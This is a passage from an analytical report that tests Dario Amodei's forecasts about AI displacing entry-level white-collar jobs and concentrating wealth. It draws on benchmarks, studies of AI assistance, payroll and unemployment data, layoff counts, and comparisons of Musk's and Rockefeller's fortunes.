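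Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) studied progress across many more occupations in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. They collected over 60,000 ratings from experienced workers of AI's performance on more than 6,000 tasks. They found that AI mostly improves gradually at many tasks, like a rising tide, rather than suddenly mastering a few at a time, like a crashing wave. This supports Amodei's view that the models are improving fairly evenly, but only for text-based tasks that a language model can attempt.

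Other weaknesses are harder to notice. In one architecture project, a client wanted a 3D model and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. The Center for AI Safety tried using an AI judge in place of its human evaluators. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as people did, partly because it couldn't operate the design software well enough to inspect the files.

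This complicates Amodei's account of how companies repair their models. Anyone can spot an extra finger in a picture, but if only an architect can tell that a plan is wrong, finding errors and collecting good training examples take longer and cost more. That difficulty may delay the repair more than prevent it.

### Why a task is not a job

All of these tests give the AI a written request and grade what it produces. A person doing the job often has to work out what the client wants, ask questions and change the work after a meeting. Patwardhan and colleagues left out tasks that depend on talking to other people, on a company's own software or on unwritten knowledge. They also found that models did worse when the request contained less background. Mazeika and colleagues excluded work that requires teamwork or contact with clients, such as tutoring and project management. Their projects cover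 only 23 of Upwork's 64 categories.

A job also requires getting many things right in a row. If a week's work consists of ten tasks, each building on the last, a model with an 85% chance of getting each one right will complete all ten without an error only 20% of the time. At 99% per task, it will succeed 90% of the time. People also make mistakes, but they often notice them before the next step, while models are still poor at checking many kinds of work.

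Brand and Burnham therefore expect AI systems that score highly to change jobs more than eliminate them. Professionals would spend less time producing work and more time planning it, delegating it to AI and checking the results, as many programmers already do.

That is less reassuring for junior staff. A senior lawyer who gives a junior colleague a clear question and the relevant documents is setting something very like a benchmark task. The tests omit less of the junior lawyer's job than of the senior's, so they are better evidence for Amodei's forecast about entry-level jobs than for his claim that AI can replace labor in general. By this reasoning, APEX-Agents is the most relevant of the four tests, and the best score on it in February 2026 was only 30%.

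### Who gains from AI assistance

Amodei's second claim is that AI moves up the range of human ability from the bottom, so less able workers lose out first. Research on AI assistance seems at first to contradict this. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant to different groups at different times. The assistant suggested replies based on patterns in the best agents' conversations. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems an hour on average. The less experienced and less skilled agents improved by roughly 30%, while the best agents became slightly faster but did slightly worse work.

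*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), a randomized trial with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, found something similar. Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave some of the consultants GPT-4. On tasks that suited the model, below-average performers improved their scores by 43% and above-average performers by 17%. On a problem the researchers had designed to be beyond the model, consultants who used AI were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer than those who worked without it.

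In other studies, stronger workers did better with AI. Otis and colleagues, in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2024), gave small-business owners in Kenya an AI adviser. Owners already doing well improved their results by about 15%, while struggling owners did about 8% worse, apparently because they asked for help with harder problems. McCrory's July 2026 analysis of Claude's users, as Lichtenberg reports it, found that people who know more about a subject succeed more often and recover better when the AI makes a mistake. This is a correlation, and experts may simply ask clearer questions.

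The results may differ because the two groups have to exercise different amounts of judgment. A support agent handles one customer's problem at a time and gets a suggested answer, so the software supplies much of what a novice lacks. The business owner has to decide what to ask and whether to trust the advice. As AI takes on longer and less clearly defined work, more people may have to make such decisions, which would favor experts for as long as AI needs their supervision.

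These studies measure how well people work with AI, not how many people an employer still needs, so none of them tests replacement directly. A large gain for novices can even be a bad sign for them. Suppose an AI model does a job at a level of 70 out of 100. A worker at level 50 who follows its advice rises to 70, while a worker at level 90 stays there. But the employer could now get the weaker worker's results from the model alone. The finding that novices gain most therefore fits both Amodei's fear and the hope that AI will make workers more equal.

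SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) summarizes a study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, covering 49,610 freelancers and more than two million Upwork contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. After ChatGPT appeared, a freelancer's profile, education, job history and client ratings became about 7.8% less useful for predicting who would get hired in the kinds of work most exposed to language models, while the hourly rate became more useful. If AI helps a cheap freelancer do acceptable work, a client has less reason to pay for a better one, so experienced workers had the most to lose in this market.

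*Work at the Frontier*, OpenAI's November 2026 study with Upwork, describes a more favorable change, with larger budgets and more hours of work on AI-related projects. Both companies benefit from that conclusion, and the budgets could be larger partly because of which clients ask for AI.

Comparisons between occupations fit Amodei's claim worst of all. AI may well overtake weaker programmers before stronger ones, but it is overtaking programmers before dishwashers. Angelo (2026), in *Anthropic just mapped out which jobs AI could potentially replace*, reports on a study by McCrory and his Anthropic colleague Maxim Massenkoff in which the workers most exposed to AI earned 47% more than the least exposed and were nearly four times as likely to have a graduate degree. About 30% of workers, including cooks, mechanics and dishwashers, had no exposure.

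### How fast AI is spreading

The evidence for fast adoption is strongest for individuals. Generative AI, which produces text, images or code, reached about 53% of the population within three years of its mass-market launch, faster than the personal computer or the internet, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). But it is also easier to start using, since anyone with a phone can try a chatbot for free, whereas a household in the 1980s had to buy a computer.

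Amodei's claim concerns businesses, and estimates of how many use AI depend heavily on how the question is worded. The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of firms about AI in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The share using AI to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% in autumn 2023 to 9.7% in August 2025. The bureau then asked instead about use in any business function, and the share rose to about 17–18% by the end of the year, probably mostly because of the new wording.

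Academic surveys give higher figures than the Census Bureau's. Yotzov and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that around 70% of firms used AI. The Census Bureau's figure is lower partly because it counts all firms equally, whatever their size, and very small firms are much less likely to use AI.

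A firm counts as a user in these surveys whether it has automated a department or has one employee who drafts emails with a chatbot. The executives surveyed in *Firm Data on AI* used AI themselves for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming estimated that American workers were using generative AI for 5.7% of their working hours in August 2025. Using a different definition, Korinek and colleagues estimated the share at 1.4% of all work in mid-2026.

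Amodei is therefore right that AI is spreading quickly. His comparison with every previous technology is hard to verify for businesses, because few surveys asked firms comparable questions when electricity or computers were new. His forecast depends more on how much of their work firms do with AI than on how quickly they adopt it, since nearly every company could adopt AI within five years and still use it for a small part of its work.

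### What the records of Claude's use can tell

Anthropic studies its own customers in a series of reports called the Anthropic Economic Index. Software matches sampled conversations with Claude to tasks in O*NET, the US Labor Department's database of occupations, without researchers having to read them. The software also classifies a conversation as automation if the user hands over a task with little further involvement, and as augmentation if the user and Claude go back and forth, or if the user wants to learn something or check their own work.

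In November 2025, 52% of conversations on Claude's website and apps were augmentation and 45% were automation. Automation had been slightly ahead three months earlier, so the trend was not simply toward handing over more work. Automation was more common among businesses that build Claude into their own software, making up 77% of their use according to Anthropic's September 2025 report. If displacement comes from companies redesigning their operations around AI, the business figure matters more.

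But automation in this sense doesn't mean that anyone has lost work. A manager who asks Claude for a report that nobody would otherwise have written has automated a task without displacing anyone. And augmentation could lead a company to cut jobs, if each employee worked so much faster with Claude that the company needed fewer of them.

Massenkoff and McCrory used the records to calculate "observed exposure", which compares the tasks that language models could help with to those for which people already use Claude at work. For example, a language model could authorize routine drug refills for a doctor, but they had not seen Claude doing so. In computer and mathematical occupations, language models could help with 94% of tasks, and people used Claude for 33%. Angelo reports that they attribute the gap to legal limits, weaknesses in the models, missing software and the need for human review,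 and that they expect it to close.

The 94% figure relies on ratings from 2023 of whether a language model, with suitable software, could at least halve the time a task takes. That is a much lower standard than doing the task without a person, so the gap doesn't measure how many jobs companies could already automate.

Records from one company have other limits. Claude is especially popular with programmers, so its users are a poor sample of the workforce. The records omit everything people do with ChatGPT, Gemini and other models, which makes AI use look lower than it is. They also omit what happens after a conversation ends, such as whether the user discarded the answer or the employer hired one fewer person. Anthropic also has an interest in the results, though it isn't obvious in which direction, since heavy use helps sell Claude but signs of displacement invite regulation.

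In July 2026, McCrory drew on 18 months of this research to report that no occupation in O*NET has all its tasks handled by Claude, and that complex work still depends on people to direct AI systems and catch their errors. Lichtenberg saw this as part of the evidence against Amodei's idea of a general labor substitute. It is good evidence that Claude was not yet a general substitute in mid-2026, but Amodei had never said that it was.

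The finding is weaker as evidence about the future. O*NET gives a typical occupation 20 or so tasks, often including meetings, supervision or physical work, and a single task without recorded use of Claude is enough to keep an occupation off the list. AI may be unable to do that task, or nobody may have tried using it for that. Employers also don't have to automate every task before cutting staff. If AI did part of the work of ten junior analysts, four might be able to do the rest.

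## Employment and pay data

If employers were managing with fewer junior staff because of AI, payroll records and official surveys should start to show it. By December 2026 there was no sign of a general loss of jobs in the United States, but young people were finding it harder to enter occupations where AI can do most of the work. Economists disagree about how much of this AI has caused.

### The Stanford payroll study

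The best-known evidence of an effect comes from the records of ADP, the largest provider of payroll software in the United States. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) followed millions of workers at tens of thousands of firms monthly through September 2025. They divided occupations into quintiles by exposure to AI and compared how employment had changed for workers of different ages since late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

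In the most exposed occupations, which include software development and customer service, employment of workers aged 22–25 had fallen by 6%, while employment of older workers had grown by 6–9%. In less exposed jobs, such as nursing aide, young workers did about as well as older ones.

A raw comparison like this can mislead. For example, if software companies employ many young programmers and stop all hiring when interest rates rise, jobs for young programmers would disappear for a reason unrelated to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore also compared workers within the same firm in the same month. If a firm cuts all its young staff by 10%, this control removes the cut and leaves only differences between more and less exposed staff. With the control, employment of young workers in exposed occupations fell 16% relative to those in less exposed ones, while older workers showed no statistically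 significant change. The control can't remove a shock specific to exposed occupations, such as a surplus of programmers hired during the pandemic.

The word "relative" matters, as The Argument points out. Suppose the exposed and the less exposed occupations each begin with 100 young workers.

| What happens | Exposed jobs | Less exposed jobs | Relative decline | Change in all jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
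| Exposed jobs disappear | 84 | 100 | 16% | −8% |
| Exposed jobs shrink while others grow | 94 | 112 | 16% | +3% |
| Only the less exposed jobs grow | 100 | 119 | 16% | +9.5% |

The relative decline is 16% in all three cases, but 16% of the exposed jobs disappeared only in the first. Amodei's forecast is about how many jobs disappear, so his "half" is better compared with the raw fall of 6%.

### The 2026 revision

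Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) extended the records to June 2026 in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*. Since November 2022, employment of workers aged 22–25 had fallen by about 11% in the two most exposed quintiles and grown by about 10% in the other three. They report that employment in the exposed group was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three quintiles (89 is 19% less than 110). This shortfall had grown from 15% in July 2025.

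This simpler measure has replaced the 16% figure as the headline result. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, explain that after they improved their data processing, the estimates that control for firms' overall hiring still pointed in the same direction but depended more on the details of the calculation. The 16% figure is therefore less secure than it seemed in 2025, although the raw gap has held up.

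The revision also finds no widespread displacement. Between November 2022 and June 2026, total employment in the sample grew by about 6%, and employment in the most exposed quintile grew by about 4%. Among workers aged 22–25, employment fell by only about 2%. The two most exposed quintiles had employed 57% of this age group, so the 11% fall there eliminated about 6% of the group's jobs. Growth in other occupations offset about two thirds of that loss. So far, this is some evidence against Amodei's claim that new work won't make up for the old. It doesn't establish that the same people moved into the other occupations, or that the replacement jobs were as good.

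The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people. Young workers quit or lost their jobs less often than before, and the drop was at least as large in highly exposed occupations as in the others. This looks like the start of the sequence Axios described in 2025, in which companies first stop opening junior posts.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues regard the pattern of AI use as their most direct evidence about what caused the employment declines. Using Anthropic's records of conversations with Claude, they found the largest declines in occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks to the model. A one-standard-deviation increase in this kind of use was associated with roughly 10% lower employment growth for workers aged 22–25, and the association was weaker for older workers. In occupations where people mostly work alongside Claude, employment was flat or rising.

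One possible explanation is that AI substitutes for codified knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks, and complements tacit knowledge, which comes from practice. New graduates have much more codified knowledge than tacit knowledge. If this is right, employers are cutting the jobs where people used to gain the tacit knowledge that protects older workers.

### Studies that find little or no effect

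In their March 2026 study, Anthropic researchers Massenkoff and McCrory looked for rising unemployment rather than falling employment. They applied their measure of observed AI exposure to the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate. Since ChatGPT's release, unemployment had risen slightly more among the most exposed quarter of workers than among the 30% with no exposure, but the difference was indistinguishable from zero.

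Massenkoff and McCrory estimate that their method could detect a difference in unemployment of about one percentage point. It would therefore detect a "Great Recession for white-collar workers," in which unemployment in the exposed group doubled from 3% to 6%, but not a rise of less than about a point. The exposed group is a quarter of the American labor force, or roughly 40 million people, so about 400,000 of them could lose their jobs to AI without the study detecting it.

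There is tentative evidence that hiring of young workers fell in the most exposed occupations. Each month about 2% of workers aged 22–25 started a job in one of the least exposed occupations, and that rate held steady. The rate for the most exposed occupations dropped by about half a percentage point after the two trends separated in 2024. Averaged over the whole period since ChatGPT's release, it was 14% lower than in 2022, which was barely statistically significant. Workers over 25 had no such drop. Some of the young people who weren't hired may have stayed in other jobs or gone back to school.

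Lichtenberg reports that McCrory repeated the analysis with newer data in July 2026 and again found that unemployment had not worsened for exposed workers relative to others. Job openings roughly matched the number of unemployed people, and the share of prime-age adults with jobs was near its highest in decades. McCrory acknowledged that hiring of young people in exposed jobs had weakened over the past year. He forecast that AI would not noticeably raise unemployment over the following year.

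Lichtenberg argues that if employers were replacing junior consultants, lawyers and analysts at the pace Amodei described, McCrory's figures should already show it. The figures would show layoffs, but they would miss graduates who have never had a job, because the survey classifies unemployed people by their last occupation. Unemployment by occupation is therefore a poor test of a forecast about entry-level jobs, and McCrory's result is better evidence about experienced workers.

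The Budget Lab at Yale looks more broadly at how the workforce divides among occupations. Its original analysis, described in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, found mostly stability in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The lab's update of 14 October 2026 still found no connection between AI use and either employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

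This is hard to reconcile with widespread displacement but consistent with the Stanford results. If workers aged 22–25 make up 10% of an occupation and their number falls by 11%, the occupation shrinks by about 1%. That hardly changes the occupational mix, even if it matters a great deal to people leaving college.

Danish data allow a more precise test because researchers can link workers' survey answers about AI to official records of their pay and hours. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, did this for 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI. It found no significant effect of chatbots on earnings or hours in any of the occupations, and ruled out average effects larger than 1%. Workers who used chatbots saved only about 3% of their time. But the surveys date from late 2023 and 2024, before AI agents could do much work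 on their own, and they covered only people with jobs, so they missed graduates who weren't hired.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, reasoned that the summer of 2026 might be the first in which enough companies used AI for an effect on new graduates to show up. Unemployment among recent graduates in June, July and August did not spike compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader rate did not increase significantly in 2026 either.

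### Evidence from central banks and graduates' records

Researchers at the regional banks of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, mostly find a real but limited effect. Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, reports that unemployment has risen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, especially for the young. People in these occupations take longer to find new jobs, though they aren't losing or leaving jobs any faster.

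Kaymak's result differs from McCrory's, possibly because Kaymak measures exposure by what AI can do, while McCrory measures it by what people already use Claude for. Employers could hire less because of what they expect AI to do, and only a capability-based measure would detect this.

The Dallas Fed found in January 2026 that the main change was a drop in the number of young people moving straight from outside the workforce, often from college, into a job. It judged the effect on overall unemployment to be slight. In September, Dallas Fed economist Tucker Smith (2026) wrote in *AI plays a role in weak labor market for college graduates* that generative AI had reduced demand for positions whose tasks it can complete more efficiently than people.

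Two Richmond Fed studies help estimate the size of the effect. In *Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates*, Borovičková and Macaluso (2026) attribute almost all of the recent rise in unemployment to a fall in the rate at which people leave unemployment. The fall is larger in occupations highly exposed to AI. But in *Aggregate or Structural?* (2026), they calculate that less exposed workers account for about half of the total fall in job-finding since mid-2023, and they call AI exposure "an important but not dominant factor." The other half can't all be attributed to AI, because a generally weak job market would have hurt exposed workers too.

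According to Fortune (2026), the New York Fed is more skeptical and concluded that overall AI exposure has little connection with falling job postings. Goldman Sachs economists found in a study released the same day that the mismatch between workers and available jobs was smaller than before the pandemic.

*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that initial employment fell by five percentage points among new graduates from the most exposed college majors. Their earnings fell by 13%, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors. This is consistent with Fairlie and Wu's finding. If the most exposed majors produced a fifth of graduates, a five-point fall among them would lower employment among all graduates by only one point, and some of those without work would not be looking for it.

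### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Yale studies the occupational mix of all workers, Kaymak and McCrory study unemployment, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues study the number of young people on payrolls. A slowdown in hiring that affects mostly people under 26 would appear strongly in payrolls, weakly in unemployment and hardly at all in the occupational mix, which is roughly what the studies have found. Most of the studies also agree that employers are hiring less, not firing more. California is an exception. *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) uses unemployment insurance claims, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite it as suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed workers with college degrees.

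The disagreement about causes is harder to resolve. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and higher rates discourage hiring. Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026) reported in January that employers who spoke to the regional Fed banks described AI's effect on employment as limited, though one IT services firm had paused hiring while it considered using AI instead.

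Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer this fairly well. The occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to be the least exposed to AI, and controlling for this sensitivity leaves their result almost unchanged. The gap also kept widening long after rates peaked. They concede that their measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and may not fully capture how the 2022 rate increases affected office work.

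Trends that began before AI are a more serious problem. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank and colleagues, 2026) describes one such trend. In the ADP data, employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations rose early in the pandemic, gaining about 13 percentage points on the least exposed occupations by mid-2020. It has since fallen about 30 points relative to them. The first 13 points of that fall had reversed the earlier gain by November 2022. The remaining 17 are harder to explain as a return to normal.

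Before 2000, young graduates found work faster than people with only a high school education. Kaymak found that this advantage has been fading since then, as Business Journal Daily reports in *Job advantage for college grads shrinks, economic adviser says*. AI can't have started a decline that began more than 20 years ago, but it could be speeding it up.

Education also weakens the Stanford result more than any other control. Without it, employment of young workers in the most exposed quintile fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed. With a control for the share of graduates in each occupation, the figure is 9 points, and in a second sample of firms it is 6 and no longer statistically significant. The control is appropriate if the pandemic damaged students' learning and employers noticed, since that effect has nothing to do with AI. But if AI is good at exactly what colleges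 teach, the control removes part of the effect the study is trying to measure. Young workers in exposed occupations that employ few graduates have also lost ground, so education can't be the whole explanation.

Remote work is another possible explanation, since new staff may learn less when their colleagues are at home. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) finds that accounting for remote work greatly weakens the link between AI exposure and junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied a similar method to the ADP records and found that the link remained. Fairlie and Wu found some evidence connecting graduate unemployment in 2026 with remote work.

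Finally, the ADP sample overrepresents large firms and exposed jobs. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers' employment in that sample's most exposed quintile fell by 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed. The relative fall was only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a much more representative government survey, and given that survey's margin of error, the true gap could be zero.

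The two sources agree closely, however, on professional, information and financial services, where the gap is 23 points in the ADP records and 21 in the survey. The discrepancy comes mostly from education, health and public administration. The evidence is therefore strongest for the industries Amodei's forecast is most specific about, which are finance, law, consulting and technology, and weakest for the economy as a whole.

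Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* reviews recent studies and calls claims of harm to particular groups of workers premature. That is fair for claims that AI alone caused the harm, but the slowdown in hiring itself is now hard to dismiss, since several teams have found it in different records. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, notes that researchers have found similar effects on young workers in Britain.

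### Pay

There is little sign so far that wages are falling toward the cost of using AI, as they eventually should if AI were replacing workers in general. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find almost no difference in base pay between occupations more and less exposed to AI. Among people who stayed with the same employer, pay grew somewhat more slowly in exposed jobs at all ages, but the difference was small compared with the gap in employment. Their data omit bonuses and shares, which make up a large part of pay in some of the most exposed jobs. Employers also rarely cut wages quickly, so pay could respond later.

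The 13% fall in new graduates' earnings in *Graduating into Disruption* can be consistent with steady pay within occupations. If a bank hires eight analysts instead of ten at an unchanged salary, analysts' pay doesn't fall, but the other two graduates earn less if they take jobs in shops. Only a study that follows graduates across occupations will record their loss.

*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) reports the opposite of the Stanford pattern. It finds that real wage growth in the most exposed occupations fell by 6.7% after 2023, with no detectable effect on employment. The largest declines were among low-paid service workers, and top earners had no significant change. The study comes from Apollo, an investment firm. It compares averages for 321 whole occupations, so it could easily miss a fall in employment limited to the young. Its results differ too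 much from the others to carry much weight until someone reproduces them.

### National figures and layoff counts

The national figures do not look like a white-collar collapse. Unemployment fell from 4.4% in February 2026 to 4.0% in November, though payrolls shrank by 6,000 in November, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). The two measures can move differently because the unemployment rate comes from a survey of households and the payroll figure from a survey of employers.

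The unemployment rate can be low even when the job market is bad for newcomers. If employers do little hiring or firing, most workers keep their jobs, but people looking for one wait longer. The Minneapolis Fed's *Are Americans still looking?* (2026) reports that the long-term unemployment rate has been stable since August 2025. But in most age and education groups, people out of work for six months or more make up a larger share of the unemployed than before the pandemic. College graduates are still less likely than others to be among the long-term unemployed, but the gap is shrinking.

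Companies attributed 208,000 layoffs to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, according to a Goldman Sachs count reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people in a normal month. Goldman also estimates that building data centers has raised construction employment by 319,000 above its trend. The layoff and construction figures aren't directly comparable, because the layoffs accumulated over three and a half years and many of those people have probably found other work. Still, they suggest that AI's direct effects on total employment have so far been small in both directions.

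Employers' stated reasons for layoffs are weak evidence because employers have incentives to misstate them. A company that hired too many people, or whose sales are falling, looks better to investors if it presents layoffs as progress. In February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half its workforce and cited AI. Angelo reports that critics, including Marc Benioff of Salesforce, said Block had other problems and might be "AI washing," or using AI as an excuse. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whom Fairlie and Wu quote, has called AI a scapegoat for job cuts, arguing that AI wasn't good enough to do those jobs until December 2025.

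The count could also be too low. A company that fears bad publicity may avoid mentioning AI. A count of layoffs leaves out companies that quietly stop recruiting graduates, and most of the evidence points to reduced hiring. Even executives who honestly attribute layoffs to AI may be acting on predictions about it, as Axios reported in 2025, rather than on what it already does.

### What would have to happen by 2030

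Amodei first made the forecast in May 2025, so on the stricter reading its five years end in May 2030. No official statistic counts entry-level white-collar jobs. The nearest substitute is the number of workers aged 22–25 in the two most exposed quintiles of the ADP sample. A public dashboard will track this number every month, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026).

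That number fell by 11% in the 43 months to June 2026, or about 3% a year. At the same pace, it would be about 22% below its 2022 level in May 2030. To be 50% below by then, it would have to fall by about 14% a year from June 2026, more than four times as fast. If the 50% is measured from 2025, when Amodei made the forecast, the fall would have to be even steeper. The current pace is too slow for the forecast to come true, but Amodei expects the fall to speed up, and data from the past few years can't rule that out.

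A fall of that size would support the forecast only if AI caused it. Junior hiring would also collapse in a recession, but so would the work done by law firms, banks and software companies. If AI were the cause, their output should hold steady or grow while they employed fewer junior staff, and the job losses should be larger at firms that use AI more. There is already a hint of this, since young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations has fallen most sharply in the states where people use Claude most. The decline would also have to appear in government data, because the ADP sample follows a fixed set of firms. It would miss both the young people hired by new companies and the jobs lost when old ones close, and Amodei expects much of the disruption to come from new companies replacing old ones.

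Unemployment of 10–20%, the range in the 2025 Axios report, would show clearly in employment data. In a labor force of about 170 million, even 10% would mean roughly 10 million more unemployed people than in November 2026. But if "disrupted" only means that AI has changed half of entry-level white-collar jobs, employment data can't test the forecast.

Evidence that AI is a general labor substitute would have to include falling employment among experienced workers in exposed occupations, not just entry-level ones, and growth in other occupations that no longer makes up for the losses. As of June 2026, employment of workers aged 35–49 in the two most exposed quintiles of occupations was about 10% higher than in November 2022.

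## Concentrated wealth and political power

Amodei treats his second worry, economic concentration of power, as separate from unemployment and even from inequality as such. He doesn't object to people making a lot of money, which he thinks normally encourages growth. But if AI were taking over the economy and single individuals held "appreciable fractions of the GDP," he would worry about a concentration of wealth that "will break society." He doesn't say how much concentration that would take.

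### Rockefeller's fortune and Musk's

Amodei compares Elon Musk's wealth with that of John D. Rockefeller, the oil magnate he calls the wealthiest industrialist of the Gilded Age, the period of fast industrial growth in the late 19th century. He puts Rockefeller's wealth at about 2% of US GDP at the time. The same share today would be $600 billion, and he puts Musk's wealth in January 2026 at roughly $700 billion. He concludes that wealth concentration is already historically unprecedented, before AI has had most of its economic effect.

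The 2% figure is a fair middle estimate. Guinness World Records' *Richest person (ever)* puts Rockefeller's fortune at $900 million at its peak in 1913, when American GDP was about $39 billion. Gross (2024), in *World's richest man ever John D. Rockefeller had "God-given gift"*, puts it at $1.4 billion at his death in 1937, or 1.5% of a much larger economy. Both pages convert the fortune to $631 billion in today's money, but that figure only matches his 1913 share of GDP. His 1937 share would have equaled about $440 billion in 2024.

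Musk's fortune has grown since the essay. The Spokesman-Review (2026) reports the Forbes estimate for 1 March, and InternetUA's *Ілон Маск збільшив статки до $890 млрд* (2026) reports the estimate for 1 December. His fortune passed $1 trillion between those dates, according to Burleigh's *Elon Musk is a trillionaire again* (2026).

| Fortune | Date | Amount | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rockefeller, at his peak | 1913 | $900 million | 2.3% |
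| Rockefeller, at his death | 1937 | $1.4 billion | 1.5% |
| Musk, Amodei's figure | January 2026 | $700 billion | 2.2% |
| Musk, Forbes | March 2026 | $839 billion | 2.6% |
| Musk, Fortune | October 2026 | Over $1 trillion | About 3% |
| Musk, Forbes | December 2026 | $890 billion | 2.7% |

Whether Musk had overtaken Rockefeller by January 2026 depended on the estimate of his wealth. Amodei's figure of $700 billion is just short of Rockefeller's 1913 peak, but *10 Richest People in the World December 2025, Elon Musk Ranks First* (Fadhlurrahman, 2025) gives a Forbes figure from a month earlier of $752 billion, which is just above it. Musk had passed that peak by December 2026. NEWSru.co.il's *BBI* (2026) reports that the Bloomberg Billionaires Index put his wealth above $900 billion on 3 December.

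Amodei acknowledges in a footnote that comparing a personal fortune to GDP is imperfect, because wealth is a stock (what someone owns at one moment) and GDP is a flow (the value of what a country produces in a year). A fortune equal to 2% of GDP is therefore not 2% of the country's total wealth. He defends the ratio as a reasonable benchmark because GDP is easier to measure than national wealth.

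The comparison with Rockefeller changes if fortunes are measured against total private wealth instead of GDP. American households owned about $186 trillion in mid-2026, nearly six times GDP, so Musk's share was about 0.5%. The economists Thomas Piketty and Gabriel Zucman estimate that private wealth in the United States before the First World War was between four and five times annual national income, which would put Rockefeller's share at 0.5–0.6%, at least as large as Musk's. "Historically unprecedented" is therefore accurate relative to GDP, but doubtful as a description of the share of wealth. The GDP ratio is probably the better guide to political influence, because it compares a fortune with the work and services that money can buy in a year.

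Musk also couldn't spend all $890 billion, because most of it is shares in SpaceX and Tesla, and selling them quickly would push down the price. Such fortunes can shrink fast even if the owner doesn't sell. InternetUA reports that in the month before the December ranking, Nvidia's shares fell by 25%, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, lost $44 billion and dropped from the top ten to 14th place. But a large shareholder can have influence without selling, because shares carry votes and banks lend against them.

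### The distribution of wealth

One man's fortune is a poor measure of how wealth is distributed in a country, because Musk could double his money while wealth among everyone else became more equal. The Federal Reserve's estimates cover all households, and *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth* (Beren, 2026) reports them for the second quarter of 2026.

| Group of households | Share of household wealth |
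|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 32.5% |
| Next 9% | 36.4% |
| Next 40% | 28.8% |
| Bottom half | 2.3% |

The top share is the highest since the series began in 1989. The bottom half's share was 3.5% that year, peaked at 4.1% in 1992, fell below 1% after the housing crash, and has only partly recovered.

Wealth is also becoming more concentrated within the top 1%. *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the richest 0.1%, about 137,000 households, more than doubled their wealth between the end of 2019 and mid-2026, from $13.4 trillion to nearly $28 trillion. The wealth of the rest of the top 1% grew 68%. The average household in the top 0.1% has about $204 million, 7.7 times the average for the rest of the top 1%.

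Stock ownership explains much of this. The top 1% own about half of all stocks and mutual funds, and Osmonbekov attributes the stock market's recent records largely to AI and technology companies. But the economist Eric Zwick pointed out to her that the Fed assumes every group owns the same mix of stocks, so its data can't be used to tell who has gained most from AI. The data also don't follow the same households over time, and some of the people at the top in 2019 are no longer there. Zwick suspects the widening gap comes more from unusual recent events than from a deep change in the economy.

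The Fed's series starts in 1989, so a record in it doesn't show that wealth is more concentrated than in Rockefeller's day. In *Wealth Inequality in the United States since 1913* (2016), Emmanuel Saez and Zucman estimated that the top 0.1% held nearly a quarter of household wealth in 1929, compared with the Fed's figure of 15% now. Their method gives higher figures than the Fed's for recent years, so the true difference is smaller. Still, the direction of the figures supports Amodei's worry better than their level does.

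### The projection of $3 trillion a year

Amodei expects much larger fortunes if powerful AI arrives. He imagines AI companies, chip makers and perhaps the companies that build applications earning about $3 trillion a year, with a market value of about $30 trillion, and personal fortunes "well into the trillions." A footnote derives the revenue. Labor earns about $60 trillion a year, which must be a worldwide figure, since American workers earn about $20 trillion. If AI captured a quarter of that market and charged a fifth of what people cost, the calculation would be:

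$60 trillion × 25% × 20% = $3 trillion

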